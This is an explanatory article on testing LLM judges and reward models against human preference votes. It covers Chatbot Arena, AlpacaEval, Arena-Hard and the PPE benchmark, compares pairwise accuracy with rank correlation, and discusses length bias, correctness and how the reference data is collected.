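# Testing LLM judges against human preferences: pairwise accuracy and rank correlation

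## LLM judges and the human votes they replace

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to pick the better of two answers to a request or to score a single answer. Developers use LLM judges to compare systems (models or particular configurations of a model) without asking people each time. For example, a company with two versions of a chatbot can give both the same few hundred requests, have a third model pick the better answer to each, and keep the version that wins more often. The usual justification is that the judge's picks resemble the ones people would have made. Researchers check this by running the judge on comparisons that people have already voted on.

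Chatbot answers need a judge because some questions have no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked two models a multiple-choice question: what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve buys bonds? It increases, and a simple program can mark that answer. They then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B listed "increasing the money supply" in three slightly different wordings, while Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Almost anyone would prefer Vicuna's answer, but no key can be used to mark it because a great many other answers would have been just as good. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer can share hardly any.

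Tests with an answer key can also miss changes that users notice. Zheng and colleagues trained the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's rating of its open-ended answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten.

Evaluators mostly ask people to compare two answers rather than grade each one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two responses they prefer.

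Human votes are expensive or slow to collect. Crowdworker comparisons for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, cost $300 per 1,000, and its developers estimate that one worker needs about ten hours to make that many. Their GPT-4 judge made 1,000 comparisons in 24 minutes for $13.60, and a judge running on the open model Llama 3 70B did it for 40 cents. Volunteer votes cost less than crowdworker votes, but developers can't control how quickly they arrive. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across more than fifty systems, and the average system had about 8,000 votes in total. That pace is enough for a public leaderboard but too slow for a developer who wants to know by the evening whether today's version beats yesterday's.

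### One battle, with a voter and then with a judge

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, supplies many of the human votes that researchers test judges against. Each vote is part of a battle, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines as a user's prompt, two models with their responses, and the user's vote between them.

Suppose a visitor to Arena asks about etiquette norms when doing business in Japan, a question from Zheng and colleagues' paper. The site sends the question to two systems and shows both responses with the names hidden, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes. Both answers cover greetings, business cards and gifts, but one adds advice on dress and the other on how meetings run. The visitor votes for one of them. Chiang and colleagues also describe buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and a visitor who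 can't decide may keep chatting before voting. The names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings.

Each vote records which system a visitor preferred on one request, but not why. Enough of these votes can be used to calculate a system's win rate, the share of its battles that it won, usually counting a tie as half a win.

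To replace the visitor with an LLM judge, a program takes the stored battle, removes the vote and the models' names, and pastes the request and both responses into a prompt. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the responses, to explain its decision briefly, and to end with its verdict, a fixed code for "first", "second" or "tie".

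On the Japan question, GPT-4 judged an answer from GPT-3.5, shown first, against one from Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer because it was "more detailed". When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, again because it was more detailed. It gave nearly the same explanation for opposite verdicts, although explanations are often counted among the advantages of LLM judges. Because order can change the verdict, Zheng and colleagues run each battle in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise they record a tie, so this battle is a tie whichever way the visitor voted.

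In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) applied that routine to 4,000 Arena battles, with five recent models as judges. Between 12% and 22% of the battles ended as ties, depending on the judge. Han and Kim had kept only battles in which the voter picked a side, so every tie is a mismatch with the human vote.

The human voter wrote the request and knows what it was for, but the LLM judge has only the text, and no prompt removes this difference.

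### Verdicts, scores and reward models

A judge can also grade one response at a time. In single-response grading, the prompt contains one request and one answer, and the judge returns a mark, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. This scales better than pairwise comparison because it needs only one batch of marks per system, while comparing every system with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings for n systems, which is 36 for nine systems and 1,225 for fifty. Marks also convert easily into verdicts, since the response with the higher mark wins.

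When a judge marks answers one at a time, two decent answers often get the same mark, so they tie even if the judge would have found a difference by comparing them side by side. On the first questions of their test set, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's marks and its pairwise verdicts picked the same winner in 97% of the cases where both picked one. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%. The researchers also expect marks to be less stable than verdicts if someone replaces the judge model, because one model may give a 7 to an answer that another would give an 8.

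As a compromise, the judge in many benchmarks compares each system only with one fixed baseline system. Fifty systems then need fifty sets of comparisons, and each system's score is its win rate against the baseline.

A reward model does the same job as an LLM judge. Developers train a language model further on a large collection of human votes, until it tends to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. To decide a battle, they score both responses and compare. Frick and colleagues treat reward models and LLM judges as two stand-ins for the same human preferences. Reward models come from training, where a chatbot under development produces huge numbers of responses that must be scored quickly, while LLM judges come from evaluation. Some of Frick and colleagues' tests involved picking the best of 32 responses to one prompt, which takes a reward model 32 scores. An LLM judge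 comparing every pair would need 496 verdicts, so the researchers gave the judges a smaller task, with five pairs per prompt.

This distinction affects how to interpret a report that a judge agrees with people. Developers fit a reward model to human votes, so they have trained it to agree with further votes of the same kind. A prompted judge's standard for "better" comes from a paragraph of instructions and whatever the underlying model already learned. Whenever someone changes the model or the prompt, it is an open question whether that standard matches the voters'.

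### Two questions to ask of any judge

Frick and colleagues measure how well an LLM judge agrees with human voters at two levels. At the verdict level, they use accuracy, the share of battles on which the judge's verdict matches the human vote. At the system level, they use the correlation between the judge's ranking of systems and the human ranking.

High pairwise accuracy does not guarantee high rank correlation, or the reverse, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Three systems, X, Y and Z, fight ten battles per pair, thirty in all. Human voters prefer X to Y, X to Z, and Y to Z, each by 6 to 4. Two LLM judges then evaluate the same battles.

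| | Human votes | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 6–4 | 6–4 | 4–6 |
| X against Z | 6–4 | 6–4 | 4–6 |
| Y against Z | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| Verdicts that match the vote | | 18 of 30 (60%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Win rates of X, Y, Z | 60%, 50%, 40% | 60%, 50%, 40% | 40%, 60%, 50% |
| Ranking | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X |

The ranking depends on which systems the errors favour. Judge 1 gets four battles wrong in each pairing, but two errors favour each system, so they cancel and the totals are right. Judge 2 is far more accurate on single battles, with only four errors in thirty, but all four go against X, perhaps because X writes short answers and the judge favours long ones. These errors are enough to put X, the voters' favourite, in last place.

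Something similar happens with real data. One of the judges that the AlpacaEval developers compared uses no model and always picks the longer response. It matches the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator. Yet its ranking of nine systems has a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A judge running on an early ChatGPT model matches people less often, at 57.3%, but ranks the systems much better, with a correlation of 0.72. The AlpacaEval developers warn that a correlation over nine systems is not very reliable, so the exact values deserve little weight, though the gap is wide.

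Han and Kim's study also covers only nine systems, but it has the advantage that people and judges assessed exactly the same battles. All five judges agreed poorly with the voters on single battles. Their rankings of the systems varied from close to the human order (a correlation of 0.89, for two of the small, cheap models) to almost unrelated to it (0.17, for another small model). These correlations use a stricter scale than AlpacaEval's, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that mistakes on single battles cancel out in the totals for only some judges.

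### From MT-Bench to Arena's automatic scores

Large-scale human voting and automatic judging arrived within weeks of each other. LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the voting site in May and reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. The same month, *AlpacaFarm* by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used prompted models to imitate crowdworkers at a fiftieth of the cost, both to produce training data and to compare the resulting systems. In June, Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. They also reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which did much to make LLM judging respectable.

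AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm. A GPT-4 judge compares each system's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline system, and the leaderboard ranks systems by win rate. Once developers began aiming for a high win rate, it became obvious that the judge favored longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the prompt given to the baseline system, which scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise. After they added a statistical correction for length, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

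Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, by filtering 200,000 prompts from Arena's visitors down to 500 demanding ones. A judge compares each new system's answers with a baseline's on all 500 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, for about $20. The main evidence for LLM judges in MT-Bench had been agreement with humans on single comparisons, but for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard it was how closely their rankings matched Arena's.

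On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of the site's past votes to generate votes on newly released systems. The first ranking takes under an hour instead of days. For systems released after the training data ended, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live voting. It also reports that the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than models such as GPT-5 prompted to act as judges.

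Confidence in LLM judges has grown as their measured agreement with human votes has risen. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using it for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. Arena considers AutoEval accurate enough to guide "critical model selection decisions", such as drawing up a shortlist before paying for a full live evaluation. On its public leaderboard, though, Arena labels automatic scores and treats them as provisional until enough people have voted.

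## The argument for testing judges against human preferences

Agreement with human votes is good news about a judge only if agreement is the right thing to ask for. The argument that it is runs roughly like this:

1. An LLM judge exists to stand in for people.
2. Developers can trust a stand-in on battles without votes only if its verdicts match the votes on battles that have them.
3. The battles with votes resemble the battles on which developers will use the judge.
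4. So a judge must reproduce collected human votes closely before anyone relies on it.

The claim that a judge's purpose is to stand in for humans is a definition, or at least a decision. Zheng and colleagues proposed GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans", and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, quote the phrase to illustrate an assumption that is widespread in the literature. Data can't refute such a decision, but developers can choose a different purpose for a judge, such as determining which of two programs passes its tests, which doesn't depend on what people would prefer.

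The rule about matching is nearly a definition too. If the judge's job is to return the verdict people would return, every mismatch is an error, and a judge that makes many errors on battles people have voted on gives developers no reason to trust it on the rest. "Only if" is arguably a little too strong, since people trust a pocket calculator on sums nobody has checked because engineers know how it works. Nobody understands a language model's verdicts that well, so tests on known cases are the main evidence. The rule also doesn't specify whether single verdicts have to match or only the final ranking, and AlpacaEval's comparison of judges showed that agreement on one can differ greatly from agreement on the other.

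The battles with votes don't always resemble the others. In an experiment from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people scored the same items on several rubrics. On task quality, which is fairly easy to verify, agreement between models and people reached 88% of the agreement among the people themselves. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%. A developer who tested one of these judges on task quality would not learn how well it agrees with people on matters of taste.

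Agreement between judges and people can also depend on the task. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had users vote between pairs of complete data analyses, then gave 500 of the pairs to three LLM judges. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the longer report 11.3% more often. In their explanations, the judges put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. Testing the judges only on ordinary chat would not have revealed this difference.

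The argument also works only if the collected votes record what people prefer in the sense the developer cares about, a condition that usually goes unstated. Chehbouni and colleagues say that judges are usually tested for convergent validity, meaning that a new measure counts as valid if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This test works only if the established measure is sound and both measure the same thing. Their example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings that is often used to test judges. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries together. Later researchers had judges rate one summary at a time, from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, and one prompt described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A correlation between scores produced so differently is hard to interpret,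 whether high or low.

### When people prefer the worse answer

The DSArena result complicates the argument because it isn't obvious that the judges were at fault. Perhaps the voters should have cared more about validation and less about figures.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd votes are a poor guide to correctness on hard tasks. Someone comparing two long proofs in a few minutes may pick the one that looks more plausible or is longer. They propose that a judge should check first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if two responses are equal on both. Under this ordering, if the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question. If both responses address the question, the correct one should win even if it is duller. If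 voters put style ahead of correctness, a judge that closely matches their votes will make the same mistakes.

Votes do sometimes reward the wrong thing. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. In Chatbot Arena the difference was a modest 8.6 percentage points, and some of that is harmless, since a user who is right deserves agreement. But the difference was 23.4 points on moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader had labelled invalid.

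In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the difference on the same kind of claim was −2.3 points, so the annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. No judge can match both groups' preferences on these claims. The researchers suggest that people may take on different roles in the two datasets. An Arena visitor picks a personal favourite, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more carefully.

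A defender of the argument can accept all this and still hold that judges should be tested against human preferences. If a company wants to know which version of its chatbot users will like, it needs a judge that predicts users' votes, including their votes for wrong answers. On this view, a judge that picks the correct but unpopular response has made an error.

Another defence changes whose preferences count. Frick and colleagues assume that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". On this assumption, correctness does not conflict with human preference, because it is what people would prefer if they knew enough. The judge still stands in for people, but they are now experts with time to check, so votes from passing visitors are no longer an adequate test. "Always" is also too strong for questions without one right answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in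 Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares a helpful response full of information, 90% of it true, with one that contains very little but is entirely true. Arena expects people to prefer the sparse one only when the stakes are extremely high.

### Picking the correct response

The objection wouldn't matter much if crowd votes and correctness were closely linked in practice. Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), can be used to check whether they are, because it scores the same judges on both Arena votes and questions with verifiable answers.

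The verifiable half draws on five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (difficult science questions), MBPP-Plus (short programming tasks) and IFEval (following instructions). For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 responses from one model and marked each right or wrong with the benchmark's checker, such as a set of tests for a program. They repeated this with four models. They dropped prompts where nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong, with exceptions for benchmarks that have few valid options. They then drew five pairs from each remaining prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and counted how often the judge picked the correct one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

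Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so they tend to be similar in style. A judge therefore can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

| Judge | Human votes | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 67% | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt | 65% | 66% | 63% | 56% | 52% | 57% |
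| GPT-4o mini, Arena-Hard prompt | 66% | 71% | 81% | 57% | 54% | 56% |
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 67% | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B, a reward model | 59% | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% |
| Longer response always wins | 60% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% |

Claude 3.5 picked the correct response in 86% of the mathematics pairs and 54% of the programming pairs, and its 67% on human votes would not have predicted either figure. With the Arena-Hard prompt, in which the judge is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, Claude scored 23 points higher on mathematics than with the simpler AlpacaEval prompt, but only two points higher on code. This is probably because a judge that has worked out a number can look for it in the responses, whereas two correct programs may look nothing alike.

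The bottom two rows are the strongest evidence against a simple link between human votes and correctness. OffsetBias-RM-8B matches slightly fewer human votes than the rule of always picking the longer response, yet it has the best score in PPE on code. The length rule matches 60% of human votes but picks the correct program only 31% of the time, much worse than chance.

PPE scores sixteen judges and reward models on both human votes and correctness. Across these, accuracy on human votes correlates at about 0.63 with accuracy on MATH and about 0.10 with accuracy on MBPP-Plus. So at least in this group, agreement with voters was a reasonable sign that a judge could recognise correct mathematics, but almost no sign of whether it could do the same for code.

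JudgeBench also suggests that a judge can match human votes fairly often and still struggle to recognize correct answers. Tan and colleagues built 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to a hard question. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, although it had matched about 68% of the human votes in PPE. The test was strict, since a judge had to pick the right response without contradicting itself when the order changed. GPT-4o had also written both responses in each pair, so these were questions it had trouble answering consistently. All these scores are for models from 2024. Newer judges would surely do better on code, but that would not make human votes a better test of correctness.

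### Rankings and benchmark accuracy

Errors on single pairs can cancel out in a ranking, so a judge with middling scores on PPE might still rank systems correctly by accuracy. Two studies of this question appear to contradict each other.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the results of eight leading models on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena and two static benchmarks, HELM and LiveBench, whose questions have reference answers. The judge-based Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with the human-based Chatbot Arena scores, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. The correlations with the static benchmarks are too imprecise to support the abstract's claim that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. With eight models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere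 between about −0.3 and 0.9.

Human votes didn't correlate especially well with the static benchmarks either, at 0.65 for LiveBench and 0.68 for HELM. If Arena-Hard's judge were just a noisy copy of the voters, its correlation with each benchmark should be its correlation with the votes multiplied by the votes' correlation with that benchmark, which gives 0.81 × 0.65 = 0.53 for LiveBench and 0.81 × 0.68 = 0.55 for HELM. Arena-Hard's actual correlation with LiveBench is almost exactly the predicted value, and its correlation with HELM is lower than predicted. Much of the weak correlation may therefore come from the preferences the judge was meant to imitate.

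Feuer and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence. They took one small model's Arena-Hard answers and changed an important fact in each, which reduced the model's score from the judge by 13%. Rewriting the same answers in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. Nobody asked people to vote on the altered answers, so human voters might have missed the false facts too. The researchers also measured models before and after preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to produce the kind of response a set of preferences favours. For one model, the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while the average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The same happened to a lesser extent with the two other training sets they tried.

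*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. The study took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the options from multiple-choice questions, and collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark. A judge without the answer key compared pairs of answers, and a Bradley–Terry model converted the wins and losses into one strength score for each model, which determined the ranking. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, this ranking closely followed the ranking by accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Only 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

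The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where 20–22% of pairs were in the wrong order. When gpt-oss-20b answered these questions itself, it got 4.9% right. OpenAI's o3, which got 59.3% right, also produced a better ranking, with about 9% of pairs in the wrong order. Two other weak judges, phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it, ranked little better than random on SimpleQA.

A judge can rank models by accuracy even on questions it mostly can't answer. In nearly 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet those comparisons alone gave a fairly good ranking. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to echo, their term for a model repeating itself after finishing its answer. Less accurate models did this more, and judges favored answers without it. To test whether echo itself changed verdicts, they added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs. o3 chose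 the answer shown first 65% of the time in the original pairs, 29% when echo was added to that answer, and 81% when it was added to the other. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the added text made no clear difference.

So the judge was partly using rambling, a surface feature that went with low accuracy. That works as long as the less accurate models are also the ones that ramble. But a developer could train a model to stop rambling without making it more accurate, and Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons. Feuer and colleagues' preference-trained models had been trained in roughly that way, and their judge scores rose while their knowledge scores fell.

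The studies also gave the judge different tasks. Remeli and Hardt compared the judge's confidence that each answer "answers the question correctly", using the same questions they used to measure accuracy. Feuer and colleagues compared overall preferences on Arena-Hard's questions with accuracy on different questions. Their eight models were all strong, which makes any ranking harder to reproduce. Remeli and Hardt used models ranging from Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed any whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, though restoring them on one benchmark changed the result only slightly.

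The two findings are therefore compatible. A judge told to look for correctness can often rank models by accuracy on questions that have a right answer, even though a leaderboard of overall preference is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge. Remeli and Hardt limit their positive answer to "this verifiable setting". Their study contains no human votes, so it can't show that a judge that agrees with people will also be good at recognising correct answers. PPE is better evidence on that point because it measures both for each judge.

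### Whether fidelity is necessary or sufficient

A judge of preference has to match human preferences, because its purpose is to predict them. If the developer only wants a ranking, the judge may only have to match the human ranking. Frick and colleagues found some practical support for testing against votes. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of one small model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy on earlier human votes was a better predictor of how well people liked the resulting model than its scores on the correctness tests were. A high score on old votes is still not enough, because the voters and requests also have to resemble the ones the developer cares about. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment shows that they may not.

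A judge's accuracy at predicting ordinary people's votes does not show whether it can recognise correct answers. OffsetBias-RM-8B predicted votes poorly but was good at recognising working programs, while Claude 3.5 predicted votes well but was close to guessing when it judged the same programs. A developer who needs correct answers should test the judge on answers that a person or program has already checked.

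Most chatbot users want answers that are both likeable and true, and Arena now measures the two separately. On 14 July 2026 Arena launched an optional leaderboard that combines votes with factuality. Automated search agents check individual claims in a sample of battles and estimate the probability that each is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false.

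Factuality counts for 25% of the combined score and votes for the rest. Arena did not base the score entirely on factuality because a model can avoid every false claim by making no claims, which would make it useless. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference and factuality scores, and calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". Arena says it does not leave the checking to voters because checking claims by hand is slow and models are increasingly better at it than people.

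## Collecting human preferences to test against

To test a judge, researchers need a human reference, which is either a set of human votes or a ranking calculated from those votes. The test determines what the reference must contain.

Pairwise accuracy requires human votes on the same responses that the judge will read. If a researcher sends two systems a question they answered last year, the systems will probably write something different, and a vote on the old responses won't apply to the new ones. The reference therefore has to store the request, both responses and the vote. It can leave out the systems' names because the calculation doesn't use them.

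Rank correlation requires the models' names but not necessarily their responses. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, for example, collect new answers to their own prompts and compare the resulting ranking with Arena's. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, which covers hundreds of models over almost three years. This history can be used to test a judge's ranking but not to measure its pairwise accuracy.

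A reliable ranking also requires enough battles between each pair of systems. In the early Arena data that Chiang and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, while Gemini Pro met Llama 2 13B in only 30. For two systems that are about equally good, the margin of error on the win rate is roughly 2 percentage points after 3,053 battles and 18 points after 30. The uneven counts were partly deliberate, since Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, where the winner was most uncertain.

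The Bradley–Terry model can compare two systems that have rarely met by using their battles against shared opponents. It gives each system i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The method works only if the comparisons connect all the systems. Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the model has no unique solution if the systems fall into two groups that never met. Doubling every strength in one group would not change the predicted result of any battle that took place. In their simulation of 2,000 battles among seven systems of known strength, a dense network of comparisons recovered the true order, but a sparse one misplaced four of the seven.

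Indirect evidence is least reliable for closely related systems. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although the two models' results against other systems implied 60.3%. They attribute the gap to voters comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ, so that the better one wins more consistently. Developers who want a judge to compare a new version of a system with the old one should therefore test the judge on direct battles between closely related systems.

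### How PPE's votes were chosen

Frick and colleagues designed the human-preference half of PPE to test both pairwise accuracy and rank correlation. They chose 20 strong and popular systems, mostly ones already trained on human preferences, because they expected a judge to find these harder to tell apart. They then sampled 50,000 Arena battles between these systems, weighted so that each system appeared about equally often. Otherwise, a judge's accuracy would mainly reflect how well it judged the systems Arena had shown most.

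Next, Frick and colleagues removed duplicates, battles containing personal information, and conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful. PPE's votes are therefore of little use for testing how a judge handles harmful requests. They then drew 16,038 of the remaining battles at random.

The votes come from 6,120 people, who cast two to three each on average. The requests cover more than 121 languages, but 8,842 are in English, and the next largest groups are Chinese (1,823) and Russian (1,779). The researchers also labelled 5,195 requests as hard and 2,564 as mathematical, so they can measure a judge's accuracy on each kind separately.

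PPE's 20 systems form 190 pairs, with about 84 battles per pair. The margin of error on a single pair's win rate is therefore around 11 points, and dropping ties makes it larger. But each system has about 1,600 battles in total, which is a much better basis for a ranking.

Frick, Li and colleagues argue in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the benchmark, that a well-aligned judge should reconstruct these preferences "with high fidelity". The standard therefore depends on what these 6,120 people asked for and which responses they liked.

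### A bigger release and some smaller sets

LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, published a much larger set, usually known as the 140k release. It contains 135,634 votes that visitors cast on 53 systems between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Slightly more than half of the recent requests are in English. Bakshi and colleagues found at least 30 decisive votes for 981 of the 1,378 possible pairs of systems.

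Researchers have to handle the follow-up votes in this release carefully, because these votes depend partly on which model wrote the earlier response. From late May 2025, visitors could continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of systems that both received the previous winner's response as context. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and one session had 118 votes. When LMArena included the later votes, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. The Gemini models did better when the earlier response also came from a Gemini model.

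Cleaning the release removes much of the data. Han and Kim kept only single-turn first votes with a clear winner and capped the length, which left 65,636 battles. Only 146 pairs of systems still had at least 100 battles.

Expert sets are far smaller because careful reading takes time. LMSYS, the team behind Arena, released 33,000 crowd conversations and 3,000 expert-level annotations of MT-Bench answers (*Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). Separately, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to relabel a sample of Arena battles, using a search engine to check facts. Each battle took three to five minutes. At that rate, one expert would need at least 800 hours to relabel PPE.

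The extra care raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against Llama 2 13B from 81.2% among crowd voters to 89.4% and 86.9% for two experts. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap in agreement between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The relabelled battles cover only two pairs of systems, which is too few to test a ranking of twenty systems.

A small set of annotated items can show whether a judge is good enough to use. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human annotators, and applies it to 20 datasets with three annotations per item. Judges that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100. More items mainly helped to compare judges with each other.

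Organisers of a small site can also check their voters more closely. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a voting site that ran for four days at a conference and online. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they tested attention by including some battles with an off-topic answer. Voters passed 100 of the 102 attention checks, but only 1,291 of the 1,685 ordinary votes remained after all the filtering.

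### Choices that change the result

**One vote or several.** Visitors write their own requests, and AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that the same prompt almost never recurs across pairs of systems. A typical battle therefore has a single vote, and when the judge disagrees with it, the judge may be wrong or the voter may be unusual. With several votes per battle, researchers can estimate the majority preference, but the same budget covers fewer requests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this trade-off and found that collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to reach statistically significant results. For ranking systems alone, many battles with one vote each may work just as well, because differences between individual voters tend to average out.

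**Ties and "both are bad".** In an Arena log of 1.8 million battles, visitors called 18.7% a tie and said "both are bad" in another 17.0%. A researcher who keeps only clear winners therefore discards more than a third of the votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model had no winner, compared with 35% for unrelated models, so the remaining votes lean towards comparisons that people found easy. The two labels also mean different things. A plain tie doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable, so it is no use for a judge asked that question. AIMS Lab scores a "both are bad" vote like a loss, while other researchers count it as half a win for each side.

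**Language.** Singh and colleagues report that the mix of languages on Arena has changed, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Restricting a reference to English makes it more uniform but can leave too little data. Han and Kim found that doing so in the 140k release would have left only three pairs of systems with at least 100 battles.

Easy requests hide differences between systems. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. A reference full of film questions would make these systems look nearly equal, so it would be a weak test of a judge. Comparing closely matched systems has a similar effect. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the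 gap between two items affects how much a judge disagrees with people and with itself. Accuracy scores from two references are therefore hard to compare if only one consists mostly of pairs with a large gap.

These choices don't make Arena's visitors typical of all chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expect them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Singh and colleagues point out that the 33,000 conversations released in 2023 include dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Arena also capped prompts at 12,000 characters, so its votes are a poor test of a judge that scores summaries of long documents.

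### Leakage and ageing

Once a reference is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. A judge trained on the votes could reproduce them without being any better at judging new battles. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't entirely solve the problem, because visitors repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

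They also measured how much training on Arena data can help by training three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The copies' win rates on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, while their scores on the MMLU exam fell slightly. The experiment tested models that answer requests, but a judge trained on similar data could plausibly gain in the same way. The safest reference therefore consists of votes that people cast after the judge's training cutoff.

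New votes are also necessary because the systems improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, calculate that a typical system on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. PPE's twenty systems include GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. A judge that can spot their mistakes may not spot the subtler mistakes of the systems it has to compare today.

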